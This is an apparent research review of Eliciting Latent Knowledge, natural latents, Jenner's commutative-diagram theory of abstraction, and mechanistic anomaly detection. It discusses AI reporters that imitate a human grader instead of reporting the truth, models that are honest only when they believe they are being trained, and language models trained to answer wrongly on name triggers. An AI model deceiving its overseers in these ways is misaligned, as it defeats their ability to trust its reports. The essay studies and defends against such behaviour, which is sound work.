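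The main theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. In the exact case, redundancy means that Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since they are also always equal, they must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

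The theorem tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. You can usually tell from the second batch whether the first had more heads or more tails. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

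If the human is Alice and the AI is Bob, the theorem guarantees that some τ exists for every natural human concept. Wentworth's earlier condition described what a summary must preserve to predict things far away, and the theorem adds conditions under which two such summaries must match. This is a real advance on the diagrams, which take candidate translations as given. But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem does not find τ. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

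The vault is a hard case for the theorem. Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras, and suppose a burglar may rig both or neither. Either camera reveals whether the cameras show a diamond. If the footage has nothing else in common, whether the cameras show a diamond is a natural latent, and it is also what the human simulator reports. Whether the diamond is really there is not natural over the footage, because neither camera reveals it once both are rigged. It might be natural over other parts of the room, but then the human and the AI would have to make the same predictions about those parts, and the AI may predict them better than the human does.

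### Eliciting Latent Knowledge in 2025 and 2026

People had already tried and failed to solve worst-case ELK when Jenner wrote, and the problem was still open in 2026. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, the contest in early 2022 drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes, but most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an AI honest if it gives the answer its own model makes most probable. If the people or systems grading the answers make mistakes the AI can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable AI trained on those grades ends up simulating the grader. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator, provided that the training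 method doesn't favor some AIs over others that perform equally well.

The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, because it does not cover methods that look inside the AI or favour honest reporters in some other way. It shows that the methods it does cover cannot guarantee an honest reporter, though they might still produce one. More importantly for ontology identification, Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the humans use the same variables, so a shared ontology would not be enough to remove the human simulator. They leave mismatched ontologies to future work and offer no solution to ELK.

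Another approach is to build an AI that already reasons in human terms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design called Scientist AI, which must express the latent variables it reasons with as natural-language sentences. These sentences have to contribute to its predictions, which discourages explanations that merely sound plausible. The design also distinguishes a fact from someone's statement of that fact, so people can ask whether the diamond is there, not just what a person would say. The paper describes this as a partial remedy, since it reaches only knowledge that the AI can put into words. Christiano and colleagues were most worried about knowledge that the AI can't express this way.

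ARC has moved to a more basic question. *Competing with sampling* (2025) announced a new focus on understanding a neural network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. A later overview by one of ARC's researchers describes a plan to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analysing its internal structure, without waiting for an example. The overview says that mechanistic anomaly detection, which is meant to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, is "mostly on the back burner". It also lists as unsolved the problem of distinguishing an AI that makes the world good from one that makes the user think it is good. ARC has recently spent very little time on this problem, which is close to that of distinguishing the direct translator from the human simulator.

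In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced a return as ARC's executive director to work on this plan. Christiano hopes that explaining why a model answers correctly in training would let researchers predict when it will stop doing so, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan requires that such explanations exist and that finding them is not much harder than training the model. Christiano thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan fails, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

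## Making the test exact and applying it to neural networks

After the 2022 post, Jenner set aside the choice of τ and returned to the test for a single ontology. Jenner had given no general rule for operations other than the passage of time, did not know whether there is always one smallest good ontology, and had not defined "approximately". Readers also pointed out that others had been using the same diagram for years.

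### Earlier versions of the diagram

One commenter, Generallyer, linked *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022), a review of research on models of cause and effect. In a structural causal model, each variable has a rule that computes it from its direct causes and an unobserved background factor. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values and lets the rules compute the rest. In the research Zennaro reviews, a simple model counts as an abstraction of a detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening in the simple model. This condition is the prediction square with an intervention in place of T.

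The causal version fails for the same reason as Jenner's. Xia and Bareinboim write in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that most definitions of causal abstraction fail when two interventions have different effects but look the same in the simple model. Total cholesterol, for example, combines LDL and HDL. A drug that raises LDL and a drug that raises HDL by the same amount look identical in a model that contains only the total, though they may affect the heart differently.

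Another commenter, Weekend Editor, a retired physicist and statistician, had published the same commutative diagram in 1991. That paper was about systems that can be divided into modules in more than one way, with a separate simulation for each division. The diagram came from requiring the simulations to be compatible. By January 2023 Jenner had found enough other examples to write, in *Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras*, that the idea was "very, very far from new".

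Starting from Zennaro's review, Jenner found that Rischel and Weichwald (2021) had already dealt with approximation in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*. Each of their two routes results in a probability distribution, and they measured how far apart the two results are using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and largest when they have no outcome in common. The error of an abstraction is the largest such distance over all the interventions considered. Their square differs slightly from Jenner's because its routes start from an intervention on the simple model, rather than from a state of the world.

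Rischel and Weichwald also proved that the combined error of two successive abstractions is at most the sum of their individual errors. If a description of a program in a high-level language has an error of 0.05 relative to the machine code, and a flowchart has an error of 0.1 relative to that description, the flowchart's error relative to the machine code is at most 0.15. One can therefore simplify in stages and still know how large the final error could be.

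### A rule for operations other than time

In the prediction square, both downward arrows are f. For addition, Jenner had to replace the left arrow with a map that applies f to each number separately. There is essentially no other choice if the result of one addition is to be an input to the next, but this reasoning doesn't show what to do for other operations.

*Abstractions as morphisms between (co)algebras* uses functors, from category theory, to give a general rule for the second downward arrow. A functor F turns each set X into a set F(X), and each map f: X → M into a map F(f): F(X) → F(M), in a way that respects composition. The choice of operation determines F, and once someone has chosen f, the second downward arrow is F(f).

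For addition, F(X) is the set of pairs of members of X, written X × X, and F(f) applies f to both members of a pair.

```
   X × X  ---- addition ---->   X
     |                          |
     | f to each                | f
     v                          v
   M × M  - - - - h - - - - ->  M
```

Suppose f keeps only whether a whole number is odd or even. If we go across and then down, we add 7 and 4 to get 11, which f maps to "odd". If we go down and then across, f maps 7 and 4 to "odd" and "even", and h combines these into "odd". The square commutes for every pair of whole numbers.

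For random dynamics, F(X) is the set of probability distributions over X. The map F(f) adds up the probabilities of all the states that f merges.

```
     X  --- random step --->  distributions over X
     |                          |
     | f                        | add up merged states
     v                          v
     M  - - - - h - - - - ->  distributions over M
```

In the weather example from Atay and colleagues, f merges rain and snow into "bad weather". F(f) therefore turns a 1/2 chance of rain, a 1/4 chance of snow and a 1/4 chance of sun into a 3/4 chance of bad weather and a 1/4 chance of sun.

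The functor is on the left in one diagram and on the right in the other. Mathematicians call a map from F(X) to X an algebra and a map from X to F(X) a coalgebra, which explains the post's title. Coalgebras also cover tasks that involve no prediction over time. In Jenner's example of image classification, F(X) is the set of labels for every X, and the square requires f to keep enough information about each image to determine its label. If the real numbers replace the labels, the same square expresses Jenner's other requirement from 2022, that an ontology must represent the agent's objective, so both requirements are cases of one rule.

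Jenner had no independent argument that this was the right rule. The main evidence for it was that it covered the examples Jenner already had and often produced sensible new ones. For groups, a type of algebraic structure, it gives exactly the quotient groups, which were already the standard way to simplify a group. One commenter accepted that the diagrams were worth keeping in mind but doubted they would lead to anything actionable. The rule helps to state what a good ontology is for a given task, but it gives no method for finding one.

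### The smallest good ontology

In March 2023 Jenner found that there is always one smallest good ontology if the square has to commute exactly and ontologies that merge the same states count as the same.

For a finite set of states, one can find it by sorting the states into classes:

1. Put two states in the same class if they agree on whatever one cares about.
2. If two states in a class lead to next states in different classes, separate them.
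3. Repeat step 2 until every class determines the next class.

The process must stop, because a finite set can be split only finitely many times. The resulting ontology passes the test, since each class now has a single successor. It is also the smallest good ontology, because every other one must make all the same distinctions. Any good ontology makes the distinctions in step 1 by assumption. If it distinguishes two next states, it must also distinguish the states that led to them, or it could not predict which comes next. Jenner's proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a general result about repeated operations of this kind, and also covers infinite sets.

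One example is a counter that runs from 0 to 5 and then returns to 0. The table shows the classes for each of two things we might care about.

| Round | Is the count divisible by 3? | Is the count 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {0, 3} {1, 2, 4, 5} | {0} {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 1 | {0, 3} {1, 4} {2, 5} | {0} {5} {1, 2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | No change | {0} {5} {4} {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | | {0} {5} {4} {3} {1, 2} |
| 4 | | {0} {5} {4} {3} {2} {1} |

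In the first case, 2 and 5 separate from 1 and 4 because the count after each of them is divisible by 3. The three classes then follow one another in a cycle, so the smallest good ontology is a counter that runs from 0 to 2. In the second case, 5 separates first because it leads to 0, then 4 because it leads to 5, and so on until every count is separate, so the second question requires the whole counter even though its answer, like the first's, is only yes or no.

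*Research agenda*, which Jenner had posted the month before, anticipated this problem, noting that a definition requiring exact prediction would often select the full computation as its own "abstraction".

While writing up the proof, Jenner noticed that the theorem becomes trivial for a computer program if only its final output matters. If f maps every intermediate state to the final output, it passes the test for the same reason that mapping a ball in flight to its landing spot does. No good ontology can be smaller than this one, because every good ontology has to determine the output.

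Suppose a program adds 3, 5, 2 and 8 one at a time. Its running total goes from 0 to 3, 8, 10 and 18, but f gives 18 at every step. This ontology contains nothing about how the program adds, because f does all the remaining addition. Jenner had looked for the smallest ontology to rule out useless ones, but here the smallest one is useless. Jenner concluded that f itself has to be simple, either short to describe or easy to compute, and became much less convinced that smallest ontologies were useful for anything.

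Some researchers on causal abstraction restrict f in another way. In one definition that Zennaro reviews, f must compute each variable of the simple model only from its own group of variables in the detailed model. This prevents f from freely mixing all the detailed model's variables, though a single group could still be very large.

### Turning the test on neural networks

*Research agenda* applies the square to computations in general, with neural networks as the main target. X is now the set of memory states of a computation, T is one computational step, and f discards part of the memory. In a simple neural network, nodes compute their values one after another, so the memory state consists of the values computed so far. An abstraction might keep only some of the nodes, or treat a group of nodes as one module and discard the details inside it.

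When f is simple, the test can reveal something about a mechanism. For example, suppose a circuit combines many inputs into one output using only AND gates, each of which outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Let f be 1 if all the values the circuit still needs are 1, and otherwise 0. Each gate replaces two values with their AND, which leaves f unchanged, so the square commutes with an h that returns its input unchanged. This is true whatever order the gates combine the inputs in.

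The second circuit adds a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, to the first of two inputs. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, 0) both have f = 0. After the NOT gate they become (1, 1), where f = 1, and (1, 0), where f = 0, so no h can predict both. The same f therefore passes for the first circuit but fails for the second, while an f that finishes the computation would have passed for both.

Jenner hoped that an algorithm could eventually search a network for good abstractions, which people could then read. This would automate part of interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. Some uses of the abstractions would not require anyone to understand them.

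The reason to study a network's internals is less obvious if one only wants the network to behave well, because a short program that gives nearly the same outputs would be very useful even if it worked in a completely different way. Jenner hypothesized that approximating a network's internal structure is the most practical way to get an approximation that stays accurate across many inputs. A simpler model trained to imitate the network on a narrow set of inputs might behave differently on others. Jenner admitted to having little support for the hypothesis beyond intuition and a few examples, and the agenda contained no theorems or experiments.

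Researchers at Stanford had already used causal abstraction to test explanations of networks. Suppose someone thinks a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then adding the third, and guesses which nodes hold the sum of the first two. They run the network on 4, 5 and 6, copy the values of those nodes, and insert them during a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the explanation is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. This method tests an explanation that a person has proposed, whereas Jenner wanted to find explanations automatically.

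Jenner listed three limitations of the framework:

- **Approximation.** Most useful abstractions commute only approximately. A full theory would need a distribution over inputs, and h would probably have to predict probabilities.
- **Several steps matching one.** A computer that simulates another computer may need many steps for each step of the simulated one, but the square matches steps one to one. In the comments, Jenner suggested that an abstraction could also specify the moments at which f applies.
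- **Encoding.** Networks are hard to understand partly because they are huge and partly because people are bad at thinking in terms of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Discarding details helps with the first problem but not with the second.

Jenner expected moderate extensions to fix the first two and was much less sure about the third, which might need a separate solution.

### Do real abstractions leak too much?

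One commenter on *Research agenda* thought that approximation was a much bigger problem than Jenner had suggested. Programmers say that an abstraction leaks when the details it hides affect the result anyway. The commenter thought that almost all abstractions leak, so the study of abstraction should be mainly about leaks and their consequences. They gave a safety result that required the diagrams to commute exactly only a 20% chance of being useful, and thought it would probably leave out 90% of the work.

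Jenner agreed that practically every abstraction of a neural network would leak, but was not sure how much difficulty this would add. Leaks could be the central problem if errors built up. However, even exact abstractions posed other problems, such as how to find good ones efficiently. Studying exact abstractions first was reasonable if the lessons carried over to leaky ones, and Jenner had begun to check whether they would.

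How fast errors build up depends on h. If h doubles every distance, an error of one centimetre grows to more than ten metres after ten steps. If h leaves distances unchanged or shrinks them, the total error is at most the sum of the errors made at each step.

As Jenner recognised, the theorem about smallest ontologies carries over badly when small errors are acceptable, because there is then a trade-off between accuracy and size, and there may be no single best compromise. Suppose the counter has a million values and one cares only whether it is at 0. The exact theorem requires all million states, but a model with two states, "0" and "not 0", could always predict "not 0" and be wrong once in a million steps.

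Whether this model is good depends on how one measures error. On average it is almost perfect, but in the worst case, just before the counter returns to 0, it is completely wrong. Jenner suggested in 2022 that approximate commutativity would need a distribution over world states, which would let one average the error. Rischel and Weichwald used the worst case, as did *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023), which also notes that abstractions rarely commute perfectly. If the return to 0 is the rare event that someone most needs to predict, the average is the wrong measure. The commenter was therefore right that approximation changes the theory substantially, though the exact case was enough to show that f must be simple.

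### Looking for unusual reasons

Jenner then moved towards mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. In the ELK report's vault example, a rigged camera shows the same picture as a working one, but for a different reason. A detector does not have to express this difference in human concepts to flag it, so it needs no translation τ.

The prediction square could be used to detect anomalies by looking for an f and an h that make the square commute on a set of trusted inputs, then flagging any new input for which the two routes disagree. If f and h describe how the network normally works, a disagreement is a sign that it is doing something else. This works only if the error is small on normal inputs and large on abnormal ones, so leaks matter here too.

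Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a range of other detectors on language models that sometimes answered for the wrong reasons. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about subjects such as arithmetic and geography. Each question came with a name. The models learned to answer correctly when given one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when given one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

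All the detectors trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and some also trained on the hard test questions, without labels showing which were Bob-like. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among the hard questions, which used twelve other names of each kind. This made the task harder than in an earlier version, where the only names were Alice and Bob and a detector could succeed by recognising the name. Most detectors looked for unusual patterns in the models' activations, the values a network computes internally.

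Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random Bob-like case as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are some of the averages over all the detectors:

| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
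| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors' low scores for Llama on populations and sentiment are real failures, because Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on both subjects. It had not learned to do so on some others, such as which hemisphere a city is in, so a score near 0.5 there is little evidence about the detectors. On the population questions, the correct answer was always "true" in the easy Alice-like examples but never in the hard ones, so a detector might have reacted to that change.

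Some results are encouraging for the basic idea. One detector measures how far a case's activations lie from those of its nearest trusted neighbours. On Mistral, it scored 0.84 even on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, so it could not have relied only on detecting wrong answers. Another type of detector estimates how changes inside the network would affect the output, which is closer to examining the mechanism. Detectors of this type did worse overall but sometimes succeeded where the others failed. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, one of them scored 0.96, while the nearest-neighbour method on activations scored 0.51.

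No detector worked across all subjects and both models, which shows how hard the task is. Johnston and colleagues thought such methods might be useful where occasional failures are acceptable, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. They did not test detectors based on Jenner's abstractions, so their results do not show whether the prediction square would help.

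Jenner had tried that approach and discussed it in a January 2025 list of research mistakes from the previous two years. Jenner still thought that using abstractions of computations to detect anomalies might have some value, but had become too attached to the idea and wasted a lot of time on it. Several researchers had recommended trying simpler methods. Jenner regretted not comparing the idea with such methods earlier, including versions of it with parts removed, and not worrying more when it failed to beat them.
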